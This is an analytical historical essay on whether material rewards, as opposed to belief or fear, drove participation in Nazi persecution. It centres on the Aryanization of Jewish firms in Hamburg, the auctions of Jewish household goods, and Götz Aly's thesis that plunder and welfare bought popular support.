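# Material rewards, plunder and careerism in Nazi and Soviet mobilization

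## How rewards differ from belief and fear, and how to tell them apart

The Nazi and Soviet regimes rewarded many of the people who served them, while also using doctrine and the threat of punishment. Some people got cheap furniture or a firm, others a promotion, a secret payment or access to better shops. Historians try to establish who received these rewards and what the recipients did in return. It is much harder to establish whether the recipients would have done the same without a reward.

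The National Socialist German Workers' (Nazi) Party governed Germany from January 1933, when Adolf Hitler became chancellor, until the country's defeat in May 1945. It drove Jews out of public service and the professions, stripped them of citizenship in 1935, and murdered about six million Jews across Europe during the Second World War. Aryanization was the transfer of Jewish-owned firms and property to non-Jews under Nazi rule, at forced prices or by confiscation. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's Holocaust Encyclopedia, Aryanization in Germany began with nominally voluntary sales, and the forced transfer of every remaining business followed the pogroms of November 1938.

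The Bolsheviks, later the Communist Party, seized power in Russia in late 1917 and founded the Soviet Union, which lasted from 1922 to 1991. Joseph Stalin dominated it from the late 1920s until his death in 1953. Under him, the NKVD, the interior ministry that contained the secret police, carried out the Great Terror, a wave of mass arrests and executions that peaked in 1937–38. The victims included officials and army officers whose posts other people then filled.

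### One denunciation

In 1944 a German bookkeeper, Helene Schwärzel, recognised the fugitive Carl Goerdeler, a former mayor of Leipzig and a leader of that July's conspiracy to kill Hitler, and reported him. The regime executed him on 2 February 1945 (Holocaust Encyclopedia, *Carl Goerdeler*). *Betrayer Arested* (1946), a short cable from London in the Gisborne Herald, reported that she admitted taking a million francs from Hitler for it. The newspaper got her surname wrong, and the currency was presumably the Reichsmark (RM), Germany's currency at the time.

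The fortune she received does not prove that she informed for the money. A convinced Nazi would have reported one of Hitler's would-be assassins without a reward, and so would a woman afraid of what the Gestapo, the secret police, did to people who recognised Goerdeler and kept quiet. In *Die Denunziantin*, the feature film about the case, she leaves most of the money in the bank. A screenplay is not evidence of what the real woman wanted, and even real bank records showing the same thing would be weak evidence, since people also save money that they badly wanted.

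After the war, lawyers had to decide whether an informer's motive affected guilt. Bade (2001), in *Das Verfahren wird eingestellt*, a study of how West German courts dealt with Nazi-era informers, notes that a court sentenced Schwärzel to six years' penal servitude in 1947. Some jurists wanted to punish only those who had informed from selfishness or ideology, and to spare anyone with an exaggerated sense of duty. The supreme court for the British occupation zone refused to let guilt depend on motive, because otherwise the most zealous Nazis could have pleaded that they had mistaken their duty as citizens. The ruling was sensible, but it gave courts little reason to find out why people had informed. Few cases got far anyway. Of the 43 investigations of informers that Bade found at Osnabrück, 39 were discontinued and four ended in acquittal.

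People's accounts of their own motives don't help much, because they give whichever motive excuses them best. The German informer cited duty. In *Comparative Horrors*, in the London Review of Books, Timothy Garton Ash describes an East German case where the excuse was belief. A Dr Warmbier had criticised a friend of Garton Ash's, who then lost a university place. Warmbier's defender wrote that Warmbier had no selfish motives and was a Communist acting on his convictions.

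Other motives had nothing to do with the regime. *"Polenfreundlichkeit" and Pettiness* (2024), a conference paper on the wartime Ruhr, found that police officers often attributed accusations of friendliness towards Poles to personal vendettas. Gellately's *Denunciations and Nazi Germany* (1997) concluded from the research on volunteer informers that historians had to rethink what they meant by "willingness, consent, and support" in a modern dictatorship.

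### Rewards that depend on taking part

The most useful distinction here comes from *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965), an economist's book mainly about trade unions and lobbies. Olson asked why anyone pays dues to a large organisation that pursues a common interest. One member's dues make no noticeable difference to the outcome, and members benefit whether or not they pay. Someone who counts only personal gain will therefore let the others pay, even when everybody agrees that the goal is worth having. To move such a person, the organisation needs what Olson called a "selective" incentive, a punishment or inducement that treats contributors differently from everyone else.

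A selective reward is an inducement, such as a good, payment or post, that a person gets only by taking part or complying. Collective benefits, such as full employment or adequate rations, reach people whether or not they take part. Olson's later dictionary entry, *Collective Action* (2018 edition), makes the same point about beneficiaries in general, who gain from a public good without doing anything to provide it.

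Aryanization supplied both selective rewards and something close to collective benefits. After November 1938 the regime appointed a non-Jewish trustee to sell each remaining Jewish business. The Holocaust Encyclopedia reports that the former owner had to pay the trustee's fee, which was often only slightly less than the sale price. The fee was a clear selective reward, because only those who did the job received it. Later the authorities auctioned the belongings of deported Jews or gave them to people whose homes Allied bombs had destroyed. People had to bid to get anything at the auctions, but bombed-out families received goods without doing anything for the regime, so those handouts were much closer to a collective benefit.

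Olson's argument allows that collective benefits can be politically useful. A worker who is glad of a steady job may stay quiet, and a dictatorship may want nothing more from most workers. But when two workers both have steady jobs, the jobs cannot explain why only one of them joined the party.

A selection effect is a difference between participants and others that existed before they took part and can be mistaken for a reward. If party members earn more than their neighbours, the party may have paid them, or it may have recruited people who were already doing well. Lock-in is a recipient's dependence on the regime's survival, because they would lose the gain or be punished for it if the regime fell. Schwärzel's prison sentence is an example of the punishment recipients risked. Lock-in begins only once someone has accepted a reward, so it can explain why people continued to take part but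 not why they started.

### The participation condition

A simple inequality keeps the motives apart. A person takes part when

$$B + R + P \geq C$$

where B is the value the person gets from acting on belief, R is the selective reward, P is the punishment avoided by taking part, and C is the cost of the act in effort, danger and bad conscience. P has to include the odds. A punishment that the person would count as a loss of 20, with a one-in-four chance of happening, adds 5. Political scientists have used related conditions for armed groups: Gates (2002), in *Recruitment and Allegiance*, modelled rebel recruitment with a "participation constraint", which is the economist's name for the requirement that a recruit do at least as well by joining as by staying out.

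Three hypothetical clerks in one office are each invited to join the ruling party. Joining would bring each of them a promotion worth 5, but also drawbacks that amount to 10 on the same scale.

| Clerk | Belief (B) | Reward (R) | Punishment avoided (P) | Total | Total without the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced | 11 | 5 | 0 | 16 | 11 |
| Ambitious | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| Frightened | 0 | 5 | 12 | 17 | 12 |

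All three join and get the promotion. An outsider who sees only this can tell that each person's total was at least 10. If the promotion were withdrawn, only the ambitious clerk would stay out, so it changed the conduct of just one of the three people who received it.

The ambitious clerk is harder to classify than the label suggests, because the clerk needed all three motives to join. If the fear is removed instead of the promotion, the total is 8, and it is also 8 if the belief is removed. Since the clerk would have stayed out without any one of the three, "he did it for the promotion" and "he did it because he was afraid" are both true. The promotion was also worth only half the cost of joining. Olson defined selective incentives as worth more than the person's share of the cost, which is right for somebody with no other reason to act, but a smaller reward can be enough for somebody who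 has other reasons.

A reward changes the conduct only of people for whom B + P is at least C − R but below C, which here means at least 5 but below 10. If a regime has many subjects in that range, small payments will bring in a lot of them. If nearly everyone is already convinced or terrified, just as many people will accept the same payments, but very few will act differently because of them. The number of recipients is therefore a poor measure of what the rewards achieved.

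Evidence from Sierra Leone's civil war suggests that rewards, belief and fear all need to be considered. In *Who Fights?*, Humphreys and Weinstein (2008) used the testimony of former combatants to test three explanations for joining: grievance, selective incentives and social sanctions. They found some support for each. In a passage quoted by the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2008), they added that theories of mobilization had made little mention of people whom armed groups forced to join. Sierra Leone in the 1990s was very different from Germany in the 1930s, so the finding doesn't show how much each motive mattered in Germany, but it is a reason not to assume in advance that any of them played no part.

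The inequality has limits, two of them serious. The first is that rewards can produce belief. Suppose the ambitious clerk takes the promotion, spends two years among convinced colleagues, has to justify the choice at home, and ends up with a belief worth 8 instead of 3. The party can then withdraw the promotion and the clerk will stay, because 8 and 3 make 11. A historian who meets the clerk at that point will correctly see a believer but may never learn that a reward came first.

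The threat of losing a reward also works through fear. Once the clerk has the better post, the prospect of demotion works as a punishment, so the same 5 could be counted under R or under P. Olson noticed the general problem and referred his readers to other work on it. A workable rule is to count an offer as a reward if refusing it leaves the person where he would have been without it, and to count a punishment as well if refusing leaves him worse off. The rule is harder to apply when everyone else is being promoted, because staying in the same post can then feel like a demotion and may even lead to one.

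Nobody can measure these quantities in common units, so the numbers above serve only as a check on the reasoning. The vindictive neighbour in the Ruhr files does not fit unless we add a term for private satisfaction, because the regime gave such a person an opportunity but no payment.

### Four tests

Nobody can observe motives directly, so they have to be inferred from the circumstances of the act. Timing is the easiest of these to check. A reward can motivate an act only if the person expected it beforehand, so it matters whether Schwärzel knew of the million-mark reward before she spoke. Timing can rule a reward out more easily than it can prove that one worked. But people also act on vague hopes that leave no trace in a file, and a reward that arrives soon after an act may have another cause. Someone promoted into the post of a purged Soviet official may have done nothing to bring about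 the arrest.

A second test compares recipients with similar people who got nothing. This is the main defence against selection effects, and data on Nazi Party membership allow a version of it. Suppose that members earn 110 and non-members 100. Membership seems to add 10. But if members already earned 108 before they joined, and non-members' earnings haven't changed, membership added only 2. The comparison is only as reliable as the match between the two groups, and ambition, which probably matters most, rarely appears in the records.

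Historians can also look at what happened when the rules or the payments changed. This comes closest to the experiment with the three clerks, because in principle only the reward changes. In practice, the regimes seldom changed one thing at a time. Of roughly 100,000 Jewish-owned businesses in Germany in early 1933, about two thirds had closed or been sold to non-Jewish buyers by 1938. The Holocaust Encyclopedia attributes this to terror, propaganda, boycott and legislation together. These measures made buying more rewarding by driving down the price, but they also spread the doctrine and the fear. Historians therefore can't tell from a rise in the number of buyers alone whether people acted out of reward, belief or fear.

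The remaining test is to look at what happened to people who refused, which helps show how much punishment they really faced. If men turned down an order or an invitation and nothing happened to them, fear is a weaker explanation for those who accepted, although people may have feared a punishment that never came. Refusers may also have been unusual. A man with a powerful patron or a private income could have less to lose by refusing than his colleagues did.

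### Four things a reward may buy

The burden of complying, C, varies enormously with what the regime wants, and so does the strength of the evidence needed to show that people complied because of a reward. Acquiescence means not protesting, not helping the victims, and turning up for work. This is usually a small burden, so a small reward may be enough, and it is the only case where a collective benefit might work.

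People can choose to buy stolen goods without any enthusiasm for the regime. Jewish owners desperate to sell accepted 20 or 30 percent of what their businesses were worth, so the buyer of a firm worth RM 100,000 gained RM 70,000 to 80,000. The timing test cannot be applied here because the reward and the act are a single transaction. Historians can instead study who bought and who stayed away, as in the auctions of Jewish household goods in Hamburg.

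People who join an organisation pay dues, give up time and face some risk if the regime falls, while any rewards tend to come years later. That delay makes membership a good subject for the comparison test. It also means that many people joined hoping for gains they never got, and a study of actual gains will miss them.

Violence is the hardest act for most people, whether because of danger or conscience, and evidence about easier acts does not apply to it. Someone who bought a deported family's sideboard has not shown any readiness to shoot them. Denunciation belongs with violence when the informer can expect the state to do the killing. Postwar German courts tended towards a similar view, and Bade found that many would treat a denunciation as a crime against humanity only if it had had inhuman consequences. But denunciation was about the easiest form of violence to commit; Schwärzel, for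 example, had only to say whom she had seen.

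## Who took Jewish property in Hamburg

Hamburg is a good place to study who bought Jewish property because so many records survive. According to Althoff's *Flight and Plundering. The List of Moving Goods of Betty Levy* (2023), the state archive estimates that it still has 97 percent of the local currency office's files on emigrants, some 10,000 cases. Frank Bajohr used another large body of records, the claims that owners and their heirs brought after the war, to work out who had profited. His *The Beneficiaries of "Aryanization"* (1998) concludes that no other anti-Jewish measure involved so many profiteers. They profited in very different ways, and many gave the regime little in return.

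### How the state stripped an owner

Jewish owners first lost control of their money and later lost the money itself. From December 1936, the currency law let officials freeze everything a person owned if they suspected him of planning to move capital abroad. The law covered everyone resident in Germany, but in practice officials aimed it at Jews. In Hamburg they used it at once to force a wave of sales, especially of large firms. After the pogrom of November 1938, the authorities assumed that every German Jew meant to emigrate, which made all of them suspects under the law.

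Owners whose assets the currency office had frozen lived on an allowance from their own accounts. Betty Levy, who was seventy, had run a furniture store in a small town in Hesse until the Nazis destroyed it in the pogrom. Althoff found that when she came to Hamburg with her daughter in September 1939 to arrange their escape to South Africa, the office promptly halved their allowance to RM 500 a month.

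The state also took Jewish property through taxes. Heinrich Brüning's government had introduced the Reich Flight Tax in 1931, before the Nazis took power. It raised RM 0.9 million in the fiscal year 1932–33 and, after the Nazis tightened its terms, RM 342 million in 1938–39. After the pogrom, the Nazis also imposed an "atonement" levy of a billion marks on German Jews and collected RM 1.126 billion.

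What emigrants had left after the taxes was held in a blocked account. To take it out of the country, they had to exchange it through the German Gold Discount Bank, which kept a commission. The commission was about 20 percent in January 1934 and rose to 68 percent in June 1935, 81 percent in October 1936, 90 percent in June 1938 and 96 percent in September 1939. An emigrant with RM 100,000 in a blocked account could therefore take out about RM 80,000 worth of foreign currency at the beginning of 1934, but only RM 4,000 worth after the war began.

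In November 1941, a decree stripped German Jews living abroad of their citizenship and all remaining property. Officials also applied it to people they were deporting. *Der Umgang mit Übersiedlungsgut* (2024), Kleibl and Kiel's report on emigrants' belongings in Hamburg and Bremen, quotes the reasoning that deportees had moved their residence abroad by crossing the border.

In July 1938 Albert Aronson was one of Hamburg's wealthiest businessmen, with a chocolate factory, a cigarette import firm, 36 properties and a fortune that Bajohr puts at more than RM 4 million. On 12 July the tax office froze his assets. To get any money out, he borrowed RM 800,000 from the Warburg bank, and he had to sell most of his real estate at very low prices to cover the loan. The commission took RM 734,000 of the loan. He was also forced to sell his two firms for another RM 800,000, less than they were worth,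 and the money went into an account he couldn't freely use. Within six weeks he had left for London.

| Where Aronson's money went | RM |
|---|---|
| Gold Discount Bank, transfer commission | 734,000 |
| Reich, flight tax | 613,713 |
| Reich, levy on Jewish property | 245,510 |
| Secret fund of the regional party leader, for release of his passport | 100,000 |
| Aronson himself, in pounds | 66,000 |

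He kept 1.7 percent of his wealth. The sums in the table add up to about RM 1.76 million, which leaves well over RM 2 million that Bajohr does not break down. Part of it must have gone to buyers who got the houses and factories cheaply, and the Reich confiscated the rest in 1941.

A fair price did not help Jewish sellers much. In 1938 two Hamburg merchants took over the management of M. M. Warburg & Co., the bank that had lent Aronson the money, on terms that looked decent. The Warburg family was due RM 6.4 million after a deduction for its Amsterdam firm. It then paid RM 850,000 in flight tax, RM 1 million for official approval of the sale, RM 1.221 million in property levy and RM 450,000 as an emigration fee. To keep the Amsterdam firm, it also had to exchange RM 1.2 million through the Gold Discount Bank, which cost another RM 1.08 million. These charges came to RM 4.6 million, and according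 to Bajohr, taxes and levies eventually consumed all the proceeds. A generous price therefore mostly enriched the state, the main beneficiary of most of these transfers.

From February 1939 the state could also take 70 percent of the buyer's gain, measured as the difference between a firm's official valuation and the price paid. If officials valued a shop at RM 100,000 and it sold for RM 60,000, the Reich could take RM 28,000 of the RM 40,000 difference, leaving the buyer RM 12,000. But official valuations were far too low, so buyers gained more than the difference this rule covered.

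### The party's share

The Nazi Party divided Germany into regions, each under a Gauleiter whom Hitler appointed and only Hitler could remove. Many Gauleiters treated Jewish property as a local source of cash. Hamburg's Gauleiter, Karl Kaufmann, kept a fund outside the city budget called the Hamburg Foundation of 1937. The RM 100,000 that Aronson paid for his passport went into this fund. Kaufmann's people also extorted "contributions", sometimes by threats, from Jewish owners whose firms changed hands. On house sales they usually collected from the buyer, who had often paid less than the appraised value.

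Kaufmann spent the money on party organisations, on his own protégés and on what he called compensation for deserving veteran comrades. Other regions had similar arrangements. The party in Thuringia took 10 percent of the purchase price to fund pensions for its veterans. In Franconia it took 25 percent, and in the Saar-Palatinate owners had to hand over 40 percent of the proceeds.

After 1938 Kaufmann's office also had to approve every sale. Kaufmann sometimes refused a contract so that the firm could go to a local party boss instead, and some of these bosses had never been in business. Party functionaries bought houses at preferential prices. For its leadership school, the party bought an estate worth more than RM 450,000 for RM 60,000, a price its own regional treasurer called ludicrously low.

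These were selective rewards, since people got them by being in the party and in favour with Kaufmann. Bajohr describes corruption as a technique of rule that Gauleiters used to secure their members' loyalty. It is less clear what conduct it changed. Payments from a fund that Kaufmann set up in 1937 came too late to recruit a veteran who had joined in the 1920s, although such a veteran may well have hoped for something when he joined. The payments could keep him loyal, particularly to Kaufmann, who controlled the fund.

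Some officials stole for themselves. Claus Göttsche, who ran Jewish affairs for the Hamburg Gestapo, took more than RM 237,000 for his own use from an account that held auction proceeds. Willibald Schallert, who oversaw Jewish forced labour at the city's labour office, extorted property from the people under him, molested women and denounced those he disliked to the Gestapo, which deported them to Auschwitz. Nobody had promised either man these gains, but the regime seldom acted against such corruption, even though it cost the Reich revenue. An official who noticed this could reasonably count theft among the benefits of the job. Bajohr points out that there was no free press to expose the thieves and that their victims had no rights to enforce.

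### Buyers, rivals and middlemen

Even a passive buyer could expect a bargain. Valuers had to leave out a firm's goodwill, meaning its reputation, customers and earning prospects, because in the Nazi view a Jewish firm had none. They usually priced the stock at what it would fetch in a bankruptcy, about half the trade price. One valuation of thousands of watches and pieces of gold jewellery took two hours. A hypothetical shop with stock at a trade price of RM 100,000 and goodwill worth RM 50,000 could be officially valued at RM 50,000. A buyer who paid that gained RM 100,000 and owed nothing under the 70 percent rule, because the price matched the valuation.

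Bajohr looked at about 300 sales of Hamburg firms and sorted the buyers by how they behaved. About 40 percent were ruthless. They threatened owners with the Gestapo, had the owners' passports confiscated, broke contracts, and sometimes came to the first meeting in Nazi uniform. Party functionaries and the owners' own employees were prominent among them. One employee schemed to get his Jewish employer's lease cancelled, took it over, and told him, "Now we want a chance to run the place."

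Another 40 percent of buyers paid the low prices that the rules allowed and kept quiet. They behaved correctly in person and could tell themselves the deal was ordinary.

The remaining 20 percent tried to pay a fair price. Many had Jewish friends and often bought only because those friends had asked them to. The law forbade them to pay for goodwill, so they illegally overstated other items in the contract or paid the difference in secret. One buyer smuggled Swiss watches and gold chains to Amsterdam and had the rest of the firm's true value carried abroad in a suitcase.

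The proportions are rough and measure conduct rather than belief. A quiet buyer may have been as antisemitic as a man who came in uniform. The sources may also bias the proportions, because a seller who had received a secret payment or had no surviving heirs was less likely to leave behind a restitution case.

Not every purchase was profitable. Almost a third of Hamburg's Jewish firms were exporters, and Jewish partners abroad generally stopped dealing with them after the takeover. The war then cut off most of the remaining trade, and the bombing of 1943 destroyed more than half the city's commercial firms. Buyers in 1938 could not have foreseen these losses, so the losses are weak evidence of their motives, and realised profits understate what the buyers had hoped to gain.

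Comparatively few buyers in Hamburg came from the established business class. A large share were young businessmen and social climbers who saw a chance to start out on their own. Bajohr found that the old merchants worried mainly about property rights, rather than having moral scruples. They feared that if the state could expropriate a Jewish merchant, it might expropriate them next, and some spoke of a "brown Bolshevism". In January 1939 Kaufmann was still assuring the Chamber of Commerce that such fears were childish.

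By then most of Hamburg's business world had already come to accept Aryanization. The Depression, which had lasted longer in the port than in other regions, was over, and Hjalmar Schacht, the economics minister who had slowed Aryanization, had left office in 1937. Hitler's foreign successes in 1938 convinced many that the regime would last. That belief matters to the view of property as a reward, because stolen property is worth much more to a buyer who expects the regime that stole it to stay in power. But its effect can't be separated from that of the other changes.

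The Chamber of Commerce now proposed applying the harsh terms of 1938 to earlier contracts, so that buyers could avoid paying what they still owed. Trade associations had a say in which Jewish firms the authorities should close, and in early December 1938 more than 200 Jewish shops shut within a few days. Other shopkeepers gained more from a closure than from a sale, because a closure removed a competitor. For most of them the closures were much like a collective benefit, which they received without doing anything, although trade association officers who lobbied for a closure had worked for it.

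Middlemen earned fees for their work on the sales of Jewish property. Arthur Kramm, a Nazi lawyer whom the party leadership trusted, held a monopoly on sales of large Jewish firms. Another lawyer, who was president of an anti-corruption association, asked RM 30,000 for drawing up the contract on a fashion shop that sold for RM 200,000. He said openly that his good connections had made the deal possible. In Hamburg only party members could be trustees or liquidators of Jewish firms. They paid themselves large salaries from the sales, and some acquired the firms or a share in them.

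Trustees had to be party members, so their reward depended on political affiliation. Others profited from the persecution without having to support Hitler. Consuls from Central and South America sold Jews the visas they needed to escape, charging RM 5,000 a person for Argentina and RM 1,000 for Haiti. The Uruguayan consul general took shares in Jewish firms without paying for them.

### The household auctions

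Emigrants who couldn't take their money could still take furniture. Betty Levy had to list her belongings on ten pages of forms. Emigrants owed a levy on goods bought since 1933, usually equal to the purchase price, and hers came to RM 2,130.50. Carl Bürkner, a judicial inspector who checked the list, removed a coffee machine and a lamp. Levy and her daughter left in February 1940, but the war had stopped civilian shipping and their goods stayed in Hamburg. The Gestapo seized the goods in September 1941, and an auctioneer sold them to the public.

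Thousands of families lost their belongings this way. Bajohr counts 3,000 to 4,000 containers in the port of Hamburg, holding the property of emigrants from all over Germany. The Gestapo confiscated them on Kaufmann's instructions, and regular auctions began in February 1941. Kleibl and Kiel have since found that seizures had begun by July 1940. They lead the research behind the German Maritime Museum's *LostLift Database*, which traces each household's goods from packing to auction and covers an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 owner families in Hamburg and Bremen together.

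By the end of March 1943, the auction proceeds in the Hamburg Gestapo's account had reached RM 7,196,871. Across 3,000 consignments, this averaged about RM 2,400 for the contents of a home, after the auctioneers deducted their commission and costs.

When the emigrants' crates ran low, the auctioneers had other Jewish property to sell. From autumn 1941 the tax office sent them the furniture of Hamburg Jews whom the Gestapo had deported. Loot also came from Jewish homes in France and the Low Countries, including the contents of several thousand Dutch apartments in 1942 alone. By 1944 the railway had brought 2,699 freight cars of this foreign loot to Hamburg. Public auctions took place almost every day until the spring of 1945.

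The local press promised the goods to the widest possible public at reasonable prices, with preference for bombed-out families, young couples and Germans returning from abroad. Historians disagree about how far that happened. Bajohr thought these groups did get special treatment and concluded that the auctions drew in the whole population. Kleibl and Kiel concluded from sale records naming the buyer of each item that most buyers were outside the favoured groups. They were ordinary private people, along with a great many dealers. *Vorwort der Herausgeberinnen*, Kiel and Kleibl's preface to a 2026 book on looted goods in European ports, goes further and calls distribution to the needy pure theory.

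That may be a little too strong for Hamburg. Kaufmann told Hermann Göring in 1942 that the welfare office had, on his instructions, bought up whatever furniture bomb victims could use. He had a strong motive to say so, but the records do list the welfare office among the buyers, so some of the furniture probably reached bomb victims.

Valuable collections did not go to bombed-out families. *Gerichtsvollzieher als Kunsthändler?* (Kleibl and Kiel 2022) reconstructs the sale of goods belonging to Johanna Ploschitzki, a department-store owner's widow who had escaped to California. Her nine containers weighed about 27 tonnes, and selling the 1,449 lots took five days in December 1941. Hamburg's museums chose what they wanted beforehand. A justice inspector named Bürkner, evidently the man who had auctioned Betty Levy's coffee machine, wrote to potential buyers, and advertisements ran as far away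 as Munich. Art and antique dealers came from Berlin and Rostock. The two experts who had valued the silver and art before the sale also bid. One of them, a watchmaker named Paul Reitz, bought RM 11,117 worth of goods, which gave him an interest in low valuations.

People who never bid also made money from the auctions. Kleibl told the Arolsen Archives, which hold records on victims of Nazi persecution, that removal firms carried the crates, locksmiths opened the cabinets, newspapers sold advertising space and auction houses earned commission. Workers who sorted the contents received a finder's fee for hidden jewellery. Most of these people were doing their usual work for the usual kind of pay, and it would be hard to show that the money changed their behaviour much.

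Buyers could hardly have missed where the goods came from. Many of the containers stood in the open in the port, where people in Hamburg called them "Jews' crates", and a newspaper used the same term in a headline about the auctions. The auction house Carl F. Schlüter sold the belongings of about 300 owners. In *Wem gehörten die Bilder?*, Kleibl (2026) counted 11 of the firm's advertisements in one Hamburg newspaper in 1940, 76 in 1941 and 48 in 1942. In seven of the 1942 advertisements, the firm openly described the goods as Jewish property. These goods included the furniture of a Jewish old people's home.

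Researchers in Leipzig reached a similar conclusion from the business records of the Hans Klemm auction house, many of which survive. According to the German Lost Art Foundation's *The role of the Klemm and Thiemig auction houses, Leipzig*, institutions took their share, insiders secured advantages before the public sales, and most of the rest went to people who bought it for their own use and could not have doubted where it came from. Such sales took place all over the country. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection, has photographs of people queuing to bid in the small city of Hanau in the summer of 1942. The American military authorities listed some 15,000 auctions of emigrants' and deportees' goods held from 1941 on, according to Heidelberg University Library's *The Auction Market of 1930-1945*.

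Bidders could know that a wardrobe had belonged to Jews without knowing whether its owners were still alive. Levy and Ploschitzki were alive and abroad when their belongings came up for sale. Most of the Dutch families whose furniture arrived in 1942 were dead or soon would be. Sale records don't show how many bidders knew what had happened to the owners.

### Greed, conviction and fear

The publisher's description of Bajohr's *'Aryanisation' in Hamburg* (2002), the English edition of his book, attributes the conduct of ordinary citizens to "unrestrained greed", not necessarily antisemitism. His more careful article argues that ideology explains why the regime had the policy, while the wish for gain guided many of the people and offices that carried it out.

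A purchase alone doesn't show whether a buyer was a supporter. A woman who bid RM 20 for a cupboard may have hated Jews, or not thought about them, or lost her own cupboard in an air raid, and the bailiff recorded only her name, the item and the price. The clearest reason not to treat every buyer as a supporter is the 20 percent who tried to pay fairly, since many of them bought to help a friend.

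Fear is a poor explanation for buying at auction. Gertrud Seydelmann, a Hamburg librarian whose memoirs Bajohr quotes, recalled that she was told to go to the port and pick up rugs, furniture, jewellery and furs that had belonged to Dutch Jews. She wanted nothing to do with it, and she doesn't mention any punishment for refusing. She was afraid, though, to say what she thought in front of the women who were grabbing the loot. She quietly told a few whose husbands were staunch Social Democrats where the goods came from, and got them to stay away. If her account is right, refusing the goods was fairly safe, even though criticising the sales was risky. However, this is one memoir from 1994, and people tend to remember themselves behaving well.

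Her story also fits the idea that people's prior beliefs affected whether they took the goods. The women she persuaded came from families that had opposed the Nazis, and once they knew where the goods came from, their consciences outweighed the appeal of a free or cheap carpet. Others took the same offer. The comparison is suggestive, but it includes far too few people to show how many more Germans would have stayed away if they had shared these women's convictions.

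Bajohr argues that the distribution of Jewish property turned broad sections of the population into accomplices. That seems right as a moral judgement to the extent that buyers knew what they were buying, but as a claim about political support it needs more evidence. The regime asked bidders only for money, and it had already taken the emigrants' crates when it offered them for sale. An auction in 1941 can't have caused anyone to support a confiscation in 1940 unless they expected the auction. Later on, people could expect such sales. Department stores in the Emsland, a rural district to the west, regularly asked the Hamburg auctioneers about new shipments, so they at least were counting on further loot. This is evidence that they wanted the goods, but it doesn't establish whether they wanted more deportations.

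Before the deportations, officials in Nagyvárad, which belonged to Hungary in 1944 and is now Oradea in Romania, deliberately encouraged people to expect Jewish property. Because of this timing, Nagyvárad better supports the argument that people accepted the deportations because they hoped to gain property than the Hamburg auctions do. Somebody who hoped for a neighbour's flat had a reason to welcome the deportation, or at least to keep quiet about it. But German troops had occupied Hungary in March 1944 and the deportations were a national operation, so local greed did not start them. The officials' conduct is also better evidence of how they saw the townspeople than of what the townspeople were like.

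### What buyers stood to lose

People who had taken Jewish property had a reason to fear a German defeat. Seydelmann remembered wondering what would happen "because of all these things we've done". The strength of this lock-in depended on what they had taken. A former owner could trace a factory or a villa much more easily than a cupboard sold at auction. After 1945, many buyers of businesses and houses faced claims for restitution and compensation, including some whose firms had never made a profit.

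Reactions after the war suggest that the fear of losing their property tied buyers to the regime less than the amount at stake would imply. The quiet profiteers were often bewildered when former owners made claims against them, and many buyers denounced the restitution laws as immoral and said that they were the real victims. Some of this was surely for show, but a buyer who honestly believed he had made a normal purchase would not have expected to lose it if the regime fell, and so would not have stood by the regime in order to keep it.

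Most buyers of household goods never had to return them. In her work on the Bremen archives, Schleier explains that emigrants could claim for lost removal goods only if they named the missing items and showed that the authorities had confiscated them. Kleibl and Kiel found that owners got their objects back only in exceptional cases. West Germany paid compensation instead, often after years of proceedings in which finance officials and their experts cut the claimed values to a fraction. Many claimants were too poor to refuse the officials' offers.

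Works of art are easier to identify, so a few cases remain open. In 1941 Schlüter's auction house sold Rosa Sekles's Courbet landscape for RM 50. It sold for 150,000 Swiss francs in 2018 and is now in a museum in Memphis, Tennessee, which the heirs have asked to return it. Most buyers of furniture never faced a claim, but during the war they could not have known that the West German state would later pay in their place.

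## Did plunder and welfare buy the German population?

Only people with money to spare could bid at the Hamburg auctions, but the German journalist and historian Götz Aly argued that almost the entire non-Jewish population gained from Nazi plunder. In *Hitlers Volksstaat* (2005), published in English as *Hitler's Beneficiaries*, he claimed that low taxes, welfare payments and stolen food had spread the proceeds, and that this was why Germans put up with Hitler for so long. The book reached its fifth edition within months. Several historians who attacked it accepted Aly's account of how the plunder worked but rejected his calculations and his explanation of how Germans behaved.

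### Aly's argument

Aly called Nazi Germany a *Gefälligkeitsdiktatur*, roughly a dictatorship that ran on favours. *Einführung* (Süß 2005), the introduction to a set of reviews of Aly's book, says he thought redistribution and constant bribery through social policy had stabilised the regime more than any agreement with its ideology. In *Die Wohlfühl-Diktatur*, an essay for Der Spiegel, Aly (2005) put the share of Germans who benefited at 95 percent.

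Aly argues that Nazi leaders believed misery at home had caused the revolution of 1918 and led to Germany's defeat in the First World War, and that they were determined to prevent a repetition. They therefore refused to make ordinary Germans pay for the new war and fought a war of plunder instead. As the war grew more expensive, their methods became more murderous. They couldn't make peace, because a settlement would have exposed the state's bankruptcy. Aly cites a contemporary who saw part of this, Carl Goerdeler, the conspirator whom Helene Schwärzel later reported. In a secret memorandum in the summer of 1940, Goerdeler wrote that Hitler was continuing along "the comfortable path of self-deception" and that Germans would one day bitterly regret their credulity.

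Aly tried to explain both why Germans kept quiet and why the regime killed, and the two explanations don't depend on each other. Plunder could have fed German families without making them loyal or being the reason for the killing.

### How the plunder reached German homes

Germany made each occupied country's treasury pay for the army that occupied it, through occupation charges in the country's own currency. German soldiers drew their pay from this money, and German officials used it to buy raw materials, factory goods and food to send to Germany. A French farmer who sold a pig to the German army therefore got his money from the French state.

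The occupied countries printed much of the money, which pushed up prices and threatened to ruin the economies that Germany was living off. Aly showed that Jewish property was another source of funds. German advisers helped governments to expropriate their own Jewish citizens and sell what they took. In the summer of 1942 Hermann Göring, who directed much of the war economy, ordered that Jewish property in Serbia should go to the Serbian state. Serbia needed the money for its occupation charges, so the proceeds all ended up in the German occupation budget. A soldier's pay might include a little of this money, and he had no way of knowing it.

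Soldiers could buy a great deal because the occupiers fixed exchange rates in the mark's favour. Suppose a mark was really worth ten units of the local currency and the occupiers set the rate at twenty. A soldier whose family sent him RM 50 could then spend 1,000 units instead of 500. The Nation, in its review of the English edition, explains that the authorities expressly allowed families to send such money, and that spending it abroad helped hold down prices in Germany. Towards the end of 1940 the authorities also raised soldiers' pay so they could buy more.

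Once the regime lifted its limits on parcels, soldiers in France sent home more than three million a month. Soldiers on the Leningrad front, where the German siege was starving the city, sent well over three million in the first three months of 1943. Men on leave also carried goods home. In *Das Volk bei Laune halten* ("Keeping the people happy"), a 2004 summary, Aly writes that Göring's decree on soldiers' baggage, the *Schlepperlass* ("hauling decree"), led to presents that often weighed 50 kilos or more.

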